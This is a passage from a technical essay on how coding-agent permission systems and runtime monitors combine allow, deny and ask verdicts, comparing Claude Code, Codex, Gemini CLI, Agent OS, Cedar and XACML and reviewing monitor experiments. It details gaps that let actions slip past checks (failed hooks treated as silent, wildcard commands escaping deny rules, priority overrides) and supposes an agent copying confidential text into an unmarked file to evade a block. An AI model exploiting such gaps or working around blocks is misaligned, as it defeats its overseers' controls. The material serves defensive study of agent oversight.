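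They tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same command but a harmless tool.

| Evidence given to the approving model | Tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| request, dialogue and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| the same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
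| the same, plus observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without observed effects, the model could prevent harm only by blocking most safe commands too. Its median decision time was about three seconds with or without the effects report. But someone outside the agent still has to make the decision. In a rival system that showed the agent its own changes and left it to undo them, 35.3% of tasks ended in harm. The tests didn't include an attacker who tries to detect the trial run and behave well during it.

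Emails are harder because nobody can recall a sent message, so Caper cuts off the network during the trial run. The office agent could instead hold the email in an outbox for ten minutes, or send a link that the company can revoke. Either option lowers the expected harm but doesn't remove it, since the partner may open the link at once. If either option lowers the cost of harm from 1,000 to 100, the best choices under the cost table are to allow request B and ask about request C.

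The third option is to run a stronger check. Suppose a slower classifier costs 0.1 per email and has the error rates of Anthropic's two-stage classifier, which misses 17% of dangerous actions and stops 0.4% of harmless ones. Using it on request B costs about 1.9, compared with 3 for the careful reviewer. On request C it costs about 51, so blocking is still better. These figures assume that the classifier is as accurate on emails that left the other checks undecided as it is on other emails. If it relies on the same clues as the leak classifier, it will probably miss the same leaks.

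A stronger check can take over most of the reviewing from people. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, a reviewing agent handled 720 requests to leave the sandbox, each of which would otherwise have interrupted a user. It denied seven. The coding agent found a safer way to continue after four of those denials, so only three requests reached a person. In separate tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that attackers can mislead the reviewer, and that it may approve a harmless-looking request from a model that hides its intentions.

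Those four recoveries also make blocking less harmful. If the agent learns the reason for a block and finds another way to do the task, the loss from a wrongly blocked email may be 2 instead of 20, and the loss table then favours blocking both B and C. But if the agent learns that the confidentiality mark stopped its email, it could copy the text into an unmarked file and try again. Anthropic therefore instructs the agent not to work around a block, and hands control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

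## How do today's agent tools treat silence and disagreement?

None of the agent tools below uses four values. Claude Code and Codex rank their verdicts on one scale, from "allow" through "ask" to "deny", and the strictest verdict wins. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, decides by priority, so an "allow" can override a "deny". Microsoft's Agent OS, which developers place between an agent and its tools, offers four methods for combining verdicts. Cedar and the older XACML are general access-control languages. Amazon's AgentCore service uses Cedar to decide whether an agent may call a tool.

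| System | No check gives a verdict | Checks disagree | A check fails | Record of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | the permission mode decides, and Manual mode usually asks | the strictest verdict wins | a failed hook counts as silent, unless the developer sets it to block | hook verdicts in the debug log only |
| Codex rules | the session's approval settings decide | the strictest verdict wins | a script that Codex can't split counts as one command | a test command lists all matching rules |
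| Gemini CLI | built-in rules allow reading and ask about writing | the highest priority wins | Gemini CLI ignores administrator policies with unsafe file permissions | none documented |
| Agent OS | allow, unless the developer changes the default | one of four strategies | deny, but the draft contradicts itself on external services | a conflict flag and a trace |
| Cedar | deny | a forbid policy wins | Cedar skips the policy and reports an error | none, since a denial lists only forbid policies |
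| XACML | NotApplicable | the policy's combining algorithm decides | Indeterminate, if the failure could change the result | a list of applicable policies on request, without their verdicts |

### Claude Code

Developers can add checks to Claude Code as hooks, small programs that run before a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook can return "allow", "deny", "ask" or "defer", or finish without a decision. Claude Code runs every matching hook to the end, even after one denies the call. It then takes the strictest verdict, in the order deny, defer, ask, allow.

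The permission rules follow the same principle: deny rules take precedence over ask rules, and ask rules over allow rules. A hook's "allow" can't override a deny rule or an ask rule. Making a rule more specific doesn't change this order. In an example from Anthropic, a rule that denies every command starting with `aws` also blocks the harmless `aws s3 ls`, even if a narrower rule allows it.

If no hook or rule decides whether to allow an action, the permission mode does. Manual mode asks the user, except about actions it treats as safe, such as reading files in the project. Auto mode uses the classifier, "don't ask" mode denies the action, and "bypass permissions" mode approves nearly everything.

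The one way around a denial is a mod, an extension that users can install. On a machine with neither company-managed settings nor a company login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block.

By default, Claude Code treats a hook as silent if it crashes, times out or can't be found because somebody mistyped its path. Even a hook that reports an error may not block anything, because Unix programs normally signal failure with exit code 1, while Claude Code blocks on code 2. The default suits a hook that only logs commands, but for a hook that enforces the confidentiality rule, it repeats the mistake in the early drafts of XACML 3.0, where a failed prohibition was ignored. Recent versions of Claude Code let the developer set a hook's `onFailure` option to "block".

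### What "defer" does

The name suggests that the hook leaves the decision to other checks, but "defer" actually stops the agent. It works only when another program runs Claude Code without a user present, and only if the agent makes a single tool call in that turn. Anthropic describes these steps:

1. The hook returns "defer". Claude Code ends the turn without running the tool and saves the pending call.
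2. The program that started Claude Code reads the pending call and gets an answer, for example from an employee.
3. The program resumes the session, and the hook runs again on the same call.
4. The hook now returns "allow" or "deny", or "defer" again if there is still no answer.

A deferral has no time limit, though Claude Code deletes saved sessions after 30 days by default. An office agent working overnight could defer request C until someone from the legal department arrives.

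When a hook returns no decision, the other hooks, the rules and the permission mode decide immediately. Any verdict overrides that silence, whereas "defer" takes precedence over both "ask" and "allow". Silence therefore corresponds to Belnap's no opinion, while "defer" is closer to the action "ask", with a delay before the answer.

In an interactive session, Claude Code ignores "defer" and logs a warning. If the agent makes several calls at once, each goes through the normal permission steps. A developer who needs to hold an email back in every case should use "deny".

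### When "allow" only means "no objection"

Suppose a developer turns the confidentiality rule into a hook that returns "deny" for marked files and "allow" for all others. The hook's "allow" overrides silence, even though it is at the bottom of the scale and any objection overrides it. On request B, the other checks have no opinion, so without the hook, Manual mode would have prompted the user about the unknown address. The hook's "allow" skips that prompt, and the email goes out.

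The hook should return "deny" for marked files and otherwise finish without a decision. Anthropic's sample script likewise denies commands that contain `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders, and leaves the rest to the normal permission steps.

The hook for RTK, a tool that shortens command output so the model has less to read, approved commands after checking only whether RTK could shorten their output, not whether they were safe. It replaces commands such as `cargo test` with `rtk cargo test`. The code in RTK's documentation on Mintlify returns the new command together with "allow", and an issue copied on Good First Issue shows the same behaviour in version 0.28.2. `cargo test` runs whatever code the project's tests contain, so Manual mode would normally ask the user before running it. The "allow" removes that prompt, though deny and ask rules still apply.

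A later version omits the decision when a command should prompt the user. A user then reported, in another issue on Good First Issue, that the original command ran instead of the shortened one in sessions that approve shell commands automatically. Changing a command and deciding whether to allow it are separate tasks, and it is easy to get one wrong when a hook has to return both results in one reply.

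Users of Cursor, another coding tool, have reported related problems. In *Support authoritative allow, deny, and ask verdicts from hooks*, ragnoroct asked for hooks to take priority over the user's stored permissions, and a reply acknowledged a bug that leaves only "deny" working. A commenter in the same thread complains that Cursor treats an empty response from a hook as "allow". According to the bug report *beforeShellExecution hook permissions (allow/ask) ignored*, Cursor runs commands on the user's allow list even when a hook returns "ask".

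### Codex and chained commands

OpenAI's *Rules* covers commands that Codex tries to run outside its sandbox. Each rule matches the first words of a command and returns "allow", "prompt" or "forbidden". If several rules match, the strictest one applies.

A shell accepts several commands on one line, as in `git add . && rm -rf /`, where the second part tries to delete every file on the computer. Codex splits such a line, checks each part separately and applies the strictest result. OpenAI explains that a dangerous command could otherwise get through alongside a safe one.

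The two parts of the line are separate actions and both have to be acceptable, so ∧ applies here rather than pooling. If a rule allows `git add` and no rule covers the second command, grant ∧ no opinion gives no opinion, and the line isn't automatically approved. Pooling would extend the grant to both parts. Claude Code also skips the prompt only if every part of a chain is approved, and it applies a deny or ask rule that matches any part.

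Codex splits a line into separate commands only if the line is simple. If it contains a wildcard or a variable, for example, Codex applies its rules to the whole script as one command. OpenAI calls this conservative, which is true for allow rules, because a rule that allows `git add` no longer matches. But a rule that forbids `rm` no longer matches either, so the result is silence instead of a prohibition, and the approval settings determine what happens. Anthropic warns about a similar gap in Claude Code, whose rules match the usual form of a command but can miss the same program called in another way.

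### Priority lists in Gemini CLI and Agent OS

In Gemini CLI, the matching rule with the highest priority decides. Google's *Policy engine* ranks administrators' rules above users' rules, and users' rules above those from extensions and the built-in ones. Within each level, a rule's author sets its priority with a number from 0 to 999. A narrow "allow" can therefore make an exception to a broad "deny", which Claude Code's rules can't express. However, a wrong number can lift a prohibition by mistake.

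The built-in rules fill most gaps. They generally allow reading, and they return "ask" for writing files and running shell commands. When no user is present, "ask" becomes "deny".

Gemini CLI ignores the standard folder of administrator policies if the wrong people own it or can write to it. This stops an ordinary user from adding a rule there that allows everything, but Gemini CLI then also ignores the administrator's real prohibitions.

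Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, also checks rules from highest priority to lowest and stops at the first match. If no rule matches, the engine consults external policy services, which may use Cedar, and then applies a default. Unless the developer has changed it, the default is "allow", so request B goes out.

If several policies return competing decisions, a resolver applies one of four strategies:

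- deny-overrides
- allow-overrides
- the highest priority, which is the default
- the most specific scope, where a policy for one agent outranks a policy for the whole company

The resolver must also report whether the decisions included both an "allow" and a "deny", and how it chose between them. This flag, recorded next to the final decision, corresponds to Belnap's conflict. But it can't show a conflict between two rules that the engine checks in sequence, because the engine stops at the first match.

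The draft's rules for failed external services contradict each other in a way that matters for safety. The section on external services has the engine skip a service that returns an error and apply the default if all of them fail. The section on failures requires the engine to deny the action when it can't communicate with a service. If the only service is down and the default is "allow", the email is sent under the first section but blocked under the second.

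Microsoft also intends a parent folder's denial to be permanent, so a subfolder can't replace it with a rule of the same name. But the merging procedure lets the subfolder add an "allow" rule under a new name with a higher priority, and the engine would reach that rule first. Under another section, a denial from any source blocks the action, which would prevent this workaround but contradicts the default strategy.

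### Cedar and XACML

A Cedar policy either permits or forbids. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does, and denies everything else.

If Cedar can't evaluate a policy, for instance because an attribute is missing, it skips the policy and reports an error. Skipping a forbid policy can turn a denial into a grant. But if every error led to a denial, one faulty policy could block all requests. Cedar's validator reduces the risk by checking policies against a description of the data before anyone uses them.

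Cedar's response lists the policies that determined the result. The list is empty for request B, because no policy matched, and contains the confidentiality policy for request C, so the response distinguishes silence from an objection. But it omits the partner policy that permitted C, so it would look the same if no policy had permitted the request.

In XACML, the policy author chooses a combining algorithm. Besides deny-overrides, permit-overrides, "first applicable" and "only one applicable", version 3.0 has two that always return Permit or Deny. "Deny unless permit" permits a request if any rule permits it and otherwise denies it. One permit overrides any number of denials, so the algorithm is less strict than its name suggests, and it sends request C. "Permit unless deny" blocks C but sends B, and it ignores any prohibition that failed to run.

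### The rules as formulas

"Ask" isn't one of the four verdicts, so in these formulas Person stands for the user's answer. Deny and Allow stand for all hooks and rules that return those verdicts, and Pool is the office agent's pooled policy. The last three columns show what would happen to the three emails if each system applied its rule to the office agent's checks.

| System | Formula | A | B | C |
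|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Deny > (Person if a hook or rule asks) > Allow > Person | allow | ask | block |
| Codex | Deny > (Person if a "prompt" rule matches) > Allow > ApprovalSettings | allow | depends on settings | block |
| Gemini CLI | Rule₁ > Rule₂ > … > BuiltIn | allow | ask | depends on priority |
| Agent OS, default settings | Rule₁ > Rule₂ > … > Services > t | allow | allow | depends on priority |
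| Agent OS, deny-overrides | Pool[⊤ ↦ f] > t | allow | allow | block |
| Cedar | Pool↓ | allow | block | block |
| XACML, deny unless permit | Pool[⊤ ↦ t]↓ | allow | block | allow |
| XACML, permit unless deny | Pool[⊤ ↦ f]↑ | allow | allow | block |

The Claude Code formula leaves out "defer", mods and the actions that Manual mode approves by itself.

The formulas for Claude Code and Codex are also priority lists, but they rank verdicts by strictness instead of by an assigned number, so the order in which people write the rules doesn't matter.

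Because the systems differ, a policy may stop working when a developer moves it from one to another. TanStack's *Persistence (Advanced)* describes software that translates one policy for several coding agents. If an agent doesn't support a rule, the software skips it and gives a warning. A policy that allows everything except a list of forbidden commands enforces none of those prohibitions on Codex or Grok Build, another coding agent.

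### What a single scale gains and loses

A scale on which the strictest verdict wins is easy to explain, and it lets people write rules for the same agent without coordinating. In Claude Code, rules can come from the company, the project and the user, and a denial in any settings file overrides an "allow" in the others. A user can also allow all shell commands and add a hook that blocks a few of them, which is much shorter than listing every safe command.

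The scale also makes it safer to accept rules from strangers. A downloaded project may include its own settings for Claude Code. Claude Code applies the project's allow rules only after the user trusts the folder, but it applies the deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent. Unwanted restrictions can still be a nuisance. Docker, which also runs agents written by other people, lets the user's chosen mode override the "ask" rules set by an agent's author.

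The main problem is that a conflict looks like an ordinary denial. When Claude Code blocks a call, it shows the agent the reason for the "deny", while the reason for any "allow" goes only to the debug log. On request C, the agent learns that the file is confidential but not that the partner rule supported the email, so it can't tell the employee that two company rules conflict and someone should decide between them. The company also can't easily find a prohibition that is too broad, because cases where another rule would have allowed the action are mixed in with all the other denials.

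The scale also leaves a developer only three of the nine resolution rules, the ones that block on a conflict. Claude Code's Manual mode, for example, asks on no opinion and blocks on a conflict. Asking about a conflict is sometimes better than blocking, but no combination of "allow" and "deny" produces an "ask". The developer could change the confidentiality rule from "deny" to "ask", but the agent would then also ask about confidential files when no rule allows sending them.

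A system could keep using the scale to make decisions and also record disagreements. Codex's test command already lists every matching rule next to the strictest decision. Claude Code has all the hooks' verdicts when it merges them, so recording a conflict would take little extra work. Gemini CLI and Agent OS would have to keep evaluating rules after the first match. Developers who use Claude Code can already record conflicts themselves. Each hook receives an identifier for the tool call, so a developer can have every hook write the identifier and its verdict to a shared file, then search the file for calls that got both an "allow" and a "deny".

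## What have experiments with composed monitors on AI agents shown?

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers ran a set of checks on an agent and then removed some to see what each contributed. The full set usually stops more harmful actions than any single check. But most of these studies use two values, or four values that differ from Belnap's, so they give little evidence about four-valued logic.

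### Three monitors on an evacuation planner

The most detailed experiment comes from runtime verification, a field in which software compares the events of a running program with a formal specification. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, simulated an agent that plans medical evacuations for an army. Three monitors judge each tool call before it takes effect:

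- The spatial monitor tracks where aircraft and patient records may go.
- The temporal monitor tests whether the required approvals came first and are recent enough.
- The semantic monitor reads free text, such as the notes on a cargo list.

An aircraft may carry a protective medical marking, cross the front line or transport ammunition, but it may not do all three at once. In one attack, the agent takes these steps one after another, and recognising the violation requires information from all three monitors.

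Each monitor returns satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated, and the combined verdict is the worst of these. A "presumably" verdict rests on a heuristic, in this case a list of telltale words. The software tries each call on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the combined verdict is acceptable.

The team wrote nine attacks and nine benign sequences for each of two agents, the evacuation agent and one that plans supply convoys. These results held for both agents.

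| Monitors | Attacks that succeeded | Benign sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0% |
| any one of the three | 78% | 0% |
| spatial and temporal | 56% | 0% |
| temporal and semantic | 44% | 0% |
| spatial and semantic | 33% | 0% |
| all three, blocking only definite violations | 11% | 0% |
| all three, also blocking presumed violations | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows differ by one attack, in which only a word match identified a record as protected. The looser setting refers that call to a human operator. The 11% figure includes it as a successful attack, even though the operator might have caught it.

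Part of the benefit of adding the semantic monitor comes from the labels it gives the other two monitors, which identify protected records, rather than from its own verdicts. When the researchers supplied those labels from a trusted source instead, the spatial and temporal monitors together let through 33% of the attacks, down from 56%.

For comparison, the team tested a guard that judges each call without any history. It let through 67% of the attacks and refused 33% of the benign sequences, because it couldn't take into account that someone had already approved a release.

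None of the nine attacks succeeded, but nine are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 29.9%. The convoy results don't narrow this interval, because the researchers designed the convoy attacks as counterparts of the evacuation attacks.

### Larger tests and their costs

The team then generated 400 scenarios per domain by varying details such as distances, deadlines and the order of harmless steps. The three monitors together missed no attacks (interval 0% to 1.8%) and refused no benign scenarios (0% to 2.0%). Single monitors missed between 71.4% and 85.4% of the attacks, and the best pair missed 27.7%. All the scenarios are variations on seven designs, so the narrow intervals don't apply to new kinds of attack.

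The generated scenarios also exposed a bug. Two tools looked up the same approval under different names, so the monitors refused all 33 benign variants in which the agent opened an approved data channel. The handwritten attack for that tool included no approval, so both lookups failed and the test didn't reveal the error.

Refusing an action can also prevent an agent from finishing its job. In another 400 simulated missions, a simple planning program tried to evacuate a patient as fast as possible without knowing the rules. Without monitors, it completed every mission but broke a rule in 77.0% of them. With monitors, it broke a rule in none of them (0% to 1.0%) and completed 85.0% (81.2% to 88.2%). The monitors refused at least one call in 308 missions. The planner found a permitted alternative in 248 of these and gave up in the other 60, which it could have completed only by breaking a rule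 because no permitted facility was within reach.

A smaller test used a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, as the planner. With planted instructions, it reached a prohibited state in 6 of 12 runs without monitors and in none of 12 with them, though the confidence interval for the monitored rate extends to 24.2%. The monitors interfered more with ordinary work, refusing an average of 4.6 calls per run without planted instructions and 2.4 with them.

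None of these guarantees holds for actions that bypass the checks.

Rules tend to score better on attacks written by the same people who wrote the rules. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, instead used other people's data, replaying recorded agent runs through five general rules, such as "an irreversible action needs an earlier approval". The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of 483 attacks in STAC, where a series of harmless-looking calls leads up to a harmful one. But they also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's benign runs (22.0% to 37.8%), compared with none in the simulated evacuations.

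The false alarms come largely from missing information. An AgentDojo user states a task once and never gets a chance to approve a particular step, so the rules flag every payment or deletion. A missing approval is not evidence against an action if the user had no chance to give one, so "no opinion" would have been a more accurate verdict.

A rule that objects to a bank transfer only if the payee hasn't appeared earlier in the account's records did better than the general rule on payments. With it, the share of benign banking runs flagged fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. A flag became 2.9 times as likely on a successful attack as on a benign run, up from 1.8 times.

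### Why these four values are not Belnap's

The evacuation system takes its values from RV-LTL, a logic that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart developed for runtime verification. LTL, or linear temporal logic, expresses rules about sequences of events with words such as "always" and "eventually". A monitor has to judge such a rule before the sequence ends. *Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics* (2014) defines the four values as follows.

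| Answer | When a monitor gives it |
|---|---|
| true | the rule holds however the run continues |
| presumably true | the rule holds if the run stops now, but a continuation could break it |
| presumably false | the rule fails if the run stops now, but a continuation could satisfy it |
| false | the rule fails however the run continues |

"No confidential file ever leaves the company" is presumably true until one leaves, and false from then on. "The agent eventually sends the weekly report" is presumably false until the agent sends it, and then true.

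The two middle answers, "presumably true" and "presumably false", can be arbitrary because they depend on when the monitor stops watching. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) gives the example of a light that keeps switching off and on, and a rule that the light must always come on again. The rule is "presumably false" if the monitor stops while the light is off, and "presumably true" if it stops a moment later, when the light is on.

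Kekatos and colleagues keep the four values but change what "presumably" means, using it to show that a verdict came from a heuristic. All their rules concern the past or the present, so later events can't change a verdict. If the system also had rules about the future, such as "the patient must reach a surgeon", it would need to record separately whether a verdict came from a heuristic and whether later events could change it.

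With either meaning, the values form a single scale from satisfied to violated, which cannot represent "no opinion" or "conflict". They show how certain a verdict is, whereas Belnap's values show which sides have evidence.

What the team calls a guarded clause has a condition that must hold before its requirement applies. If the condition doesn't hold, the clause returns "satisfied" rather than "no opinion". For example, the rule about ammunition under a medical marking applies only once the aircraft has crossed the front line, and returns "satisfied" until then. Adding a condition to a clause can therefore remove a refusal but never cause one. PBel's "p if c" has the same structure, except that it returns "no opinion" when c is false.

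This difference doesn't matter while the software is combining verdicts, because taking the worst verdict ignores "satisfied" just as pooling ignores "no opinion", but it does affect the final result. If every clause is unarmed, the combined verdict is "satisfied" and the action goes ahead, exactly as if every clause had examined the action and found it acceptable.

The office agent's three emails show what such a system can't report. The confidentiality rule becomes a clause that applies only to marked files. The partner rule can only permit, so it contains no requirement, and the developer must either leave it out or turn it into "the recipient must be a partner". The leak classifier has to lean one way at a score of 0.5, because the scale has no value for undecided. Suppose it leans towards satisfied.

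| Partner rule | Request A | Request B | Request C |
|---|---|---|---|
| left out | presumably satisfied | presumably satisfied | violated |
| turned into a requirement | presumably satisfied | violated | violated |

In the first version, request B gets the same verdict as A, so the agent emails a stranger. In the second, B gets the same verdict as C, although no check found evidence against it. If the classifier's output leaned towards "violated" instead, the first version would give three different verdicts, but that output would signal a likely violation without evidence for one.

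Neither version reports that the partner rule supports C. The system records which monitors flagged the action and which conditions armed a clause, so an operator can trace a refusal. But "satisfied" only means that a monitor found no violation, so the operator can't tell whether any rule favoured the action.

The system also has no separate truth value for missing data, and treats any condition that refers to something that doesn't exist as false. So a missing approval counts as a violation, but a record with no known location counts as not being in a forbidden place.

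Because the values form a single scale, a two-valued system could also reproduce the experiment's attack figures. If the agent blocks both presumed and definite violations, the worst verdict leads to a block exactly when at least one monitor's verdict would. A developer could therefore reduce each verdict to "allow" or "block" before combining them, block the action if any verdict is "block", and get the same result. This doesn't work with Belnap's values, as the example of the two libraries showed. The extra values in the evacuation system matter only when it has a third action, such as asking an operator about presumed violations.

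### Permit, reject, inconclusive or error

AgenticRV, the system that Ferrando used to monitor the incident-repair workflow, translates each monitor's own verdicts into permit, reject, inconclusive or error. It can therefore distinguish a monitor that has crashed from one that is unsure. The policy that combines the verdicts uses only these four values and control settings such as priority, so a developer can replace a monitor without changing any decision, provided the translated verdicts and settings stay the same.

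There is no value for conflict. Under deny-overrides, a permit and a reject produce a block, but the log keeps each monitor's original verdict, so someone can find the disagreement later. A permit can also mean only that no condition applied, like a satisfied verdict from an unarmed clause. The history monitor's formula sets conditions only on repairs and reports, so for any other action it is automatically true and the monitor returns permit.

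The main test followed seven scripted paths with 34 tool decisions. Each monitor alone missed two of the six unsafe requests that the pair stopped, because it lacked information that the other had. The history monitor relied on a label to tell whether a report was secret, so it missed a mislabeled secret report, and it had no information about destinations. The report monitor had no information about approvals, so it missed a repair with no approval and one with an outdated approval.

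A second test varied what the history monitor could see. Here each report needed an approval for the same incident.

| What the history monitor receives | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| approvals and reports, labelled by incident | 0 | 0 |
| the same events without the incident labels | 1 | 0 |
| reports only | 0 | 2 |

Without labels, a monitor cannot distinguish an approval for one incident followed by a report on another from an approval and a report for the same incident. It therefore cannot give the right answer in both cases, and combining its verdict with others cannot correct this unless another check has the missing fact.

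Ferrando proves that the checks prevent every unsafe effect if four conditions hold:

1. Every action passes through a point where the software can hold it back.
2. The software checks and carries out actions one at a time, so each decision reflects what has actually happened.
3. A mandatory check rejects every unsafe action before the software releases it.
4. A rejection or a failed check blocks the action, and the software carries out the block correctly.

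The proof goes through the actions in order. The history starts empty, which is safe. A blocked action changes nothing, and by the third and fourth conditions, any action that gets through is safe, so the history of completed actions stays safe at every step. The third condition assumes the hardest part, that some check recognises every unsafe action.

The proof concerns completed actions, not attempts. Suppose a monitor enforces the rule "the agent never tries to send a confidential file", and the agent tries once but the software blocks it. The attempt still happened, so the monitor's RV-LTL answer is false and stays false whatever the agent does next. If the software blocks whenever the monitor reports a violation, it will block every later email, including harmless ones.

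A rejected attempt belongs in the log, but the check should evaluate the current action only against completed actions. Resetting the monitor after each rejection is unsafe because it could also erase an approval or the record of its withdrawal. In the tests, AgenticRV blocked a secret report and then allowed a public one in the same run.

### When one part makes the whole worse

Yang and colleagues removed parts of QuadSentinel one at a time on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and matching benign ones.

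| Version | Unsafe cases blocked | Safe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| full system | 85.2% | 2.3% |
| without the threat score | 81.8% | 9.1% |
| with every fact updated at each step | 85.2% | 7.4% |
| with a single referee | 100% | 34.1% |

The full system has two referees, a small model that decides first and a stronger one that reviews its denials. As with Claude Code's two-stage classifier, the second stage removes most false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through.

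QuadSentinel normally updates only the facts most relevant to the current step. In the third row, it updated all of them, which caught no more unsafe cases and tripled the false alarms. Irrelevant checks do no harm when pooled in Belnap's logic, because a check that returns "no opinion" doesn't change the result. But language models can misjudge irrelevant facts or give them too much weight.

QuadSentinel also treats a fact as false unless it has established that the fact is true. Under a rule against publishing sensitive information, it would let an agent publish a file if nothing had shown the file to be sensitive.

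*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested simpler checks with GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks in tau2-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. Four small programs, called gates, look up the booking before the agent changes it and either allow the change or reject it with a reason. The first rejection blocks the change.

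The gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% in 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750. A run succeeds only if the final database is correct, so a forbidden change usually makes it fail. Blocking such changes therefore helped the agent complete its tasks, whereas the evacuation planner completed fewer missions. With the newer GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

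Most of the benefit came from one gate. The researchers checked the rejections made by a slightly larger set of five gates against the correct solutions. The cancellation gate rejected 161 changes, all correctly, while the baggage gate rejected 42, 40 of them wrongly. Success fell when they removed the cancellation gate and rose when they removed any one of the others.

Four-valued logic wouldn't have revealed the faulty baggage gate. When another gate allows a baggage change, it only means that gate has no objection, so its answer should count as no opinion. The faulty gate's denial is then the only opinion, and combining the answers gives a denial with no conflict. Finding the fault required known correct answers.

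A gate that crashes counts as giving no verdict, so the change goes ahead. The agent can also fail a task even when a gate correctly rejects its changes. On one task, a gate repeatedly stopped the agent from breaking the policy, but the agent did not find a permitted solution in five attempts.

### Has anyone compared four values with two?

None of these studies keeps the checks fixed and compares four-valued with two-valued composition. Such an experiment would feed the same verdicts to both versions and count harmful actions, blocked good actions and questions put to people. The existing experiments mostly change which checks run. The evacuation experiment keeps all three monitors and changes how the agent handles presumed violations, but this tests the resolution rule, and both settings are equivalent to two-valued systems.

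*POLAR* (2026) comes close in a different way. Its check looks for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed tool call. A separate component then decides whether to approve the call, refuse it or ask the user. This separation would make it easy to compare several ways of acting on the same check's verdict, but only the version that refuses calls has verified comparative results.

*Secure Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) uses Belnap's values to protect an AI system while it is learning. Two bits record the evidence about who is making a request and whether its source is trustworthy. The system pools reports about the same fact and accepts a request only if every requirement is confirmed. An exhaustive search of 6,262 states in a small version of the model found no violation of its six security properties, but the test did not involve an AI agent.

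Drechsler and Plump note that the final decision is still yes or no. They think the four values help with merging reports, combining requirements and explaining refusals. A two-valued system could attach reasons to its refusals, but it would need its own rules for merging those reasons. They also warn against basing explanations on the combined verdict, because no opinion ∧ conflict is deny and would be reported as a refutation. Their own program labels both missing and conflicting evidence "teacher review", so a reviewer has to open the full record to see which it is.

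Even in this system, a requirement that doesn't apply to a request returns "confirmed", like an unarmed clause, and so counts as approval. The requirement for a trusted source originally applied only to policy changes, and the search found 21,708 cases in which the model accepted a tool call or data export from an unconfirmed source. Returning no opinion instead would have blocked every tool call, because the system needs confirmation from every requirement. The paper's solution is to apply the source requirement to tool calls and exports as well.

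## Are four values enough, and when do probabilities serve better?

Drechsler and Plump warn that no opinion ∧ conflict comes out as a denial. This problem is part of an older objection to Belnap's logic, which Didier Dubois, who studies theories of uncertainty, raised in *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* (2008). A file is either confidential or not. "Nobody knows" and "the reports disagree" describe somebody's information about the file, not further conditions the file can be in. Dubois argues that Belnap's tables confuse what is true with what somebody has been told, and therefore give wrong answers about compound claims.

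### What the tables get wrong

If nobody has any information on whether a file is confidential, "the file is confidential" and "the file is not confidential" both have the value no opinion. Joining them with ∨ also gives no opinion, even though the joint claim is certainly true because the file must be one or the other.

Dubois (2011), in *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States*, explains where the mistake comes from. "Unknown" stands for a set of two possible values, true and false. The table combines the sets for "p" and "not p" as if the two could vary separately, so it allows for a case in which both are false. Checking the possible values of p one at a time shows that "p or not p" is true in each case. The table misses this because it uses only the status of each half, which doesn't show that the halves are linked.

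Probabilities have the same limitation. Panti points out that knowing two events each have a probability of 1/2 doesn't determine the probability that both happen. It is 0 if the events are "this coin lands heads" and "this coin lands tails", but 1/4 if they concern two separate coins. Probability theory therefore requires a further number for how the events depend on each other, and a truth table has no place for one.

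The entry for conflict ∧ no opinion, which is deny, causes more trouble. Suppose one source reports that the recipient is a partner, a second reports the opposite, and neither mentions whether the file is confidential. The first report leaves open whether "the recipient is a partner and the file is confidential" is true, but the second implies that it's false. With one objection and no support, deny is a sensible result, and Dubois accepts it when the two claims are unrelated, as they are here.

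But negation leaves both conflict and no opinion unchanged, so the table also returns deny for "partner and not confidential", "not a partner and confidential", and "not a partner and not confidential". The second source rejects two of the four combinations and the first source rejects the other two, but no source rejects all four. One of the four must be true, yet joining them with ∨ gives deny. This is a worse error than with "p or not p", where the table only failed to mark a certain truth as true.

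### Beliefs or reports?

Wansing and Belnap replied to Dubois in *Generalized truth values* (2010), and Dubois answered in the same journal issue with *Author's response to Wansing and Belnap's Generalized truth-values* (2010). Omori and Wansing, in *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic* (2019), describe the dispute as being about whether the four values should be read as epistemic or informational. On an epistemic reading, a value describes what somebody knows or believes, and any competent person believes that the file is either confidential or not. On an informational reading, a value describes what somebody has reported.

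Wansing later developed the second reading in *Remarks on Semantic Information and Logic*, using Belnap's "told values". If no report about the file has come in, "told neither" is an accurate log entry, even for a claim that logic alone could settle.

That answers the first example but only partly answers the second. The denial correctly records that somebody has rejected each of the four combinations, but anyone who reads the log will think that somebody rejected the whole claim, which nobody did.

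Ciucci and Dubois (2019), in *A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic for reasoning about multisource information*, avoid the problem by storing everything each source has reported and judging a compound claim source by source. The claim has support if at least one source's reports imply it and no source's reports imply its negation. One of their examples, slightly simplified and moved to the office, has three sources:

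- The first reports that the file is not confidential.
- The second reports that the recipient is not a partner.
- The third reports that the recipient is a partner and the file is confidential.

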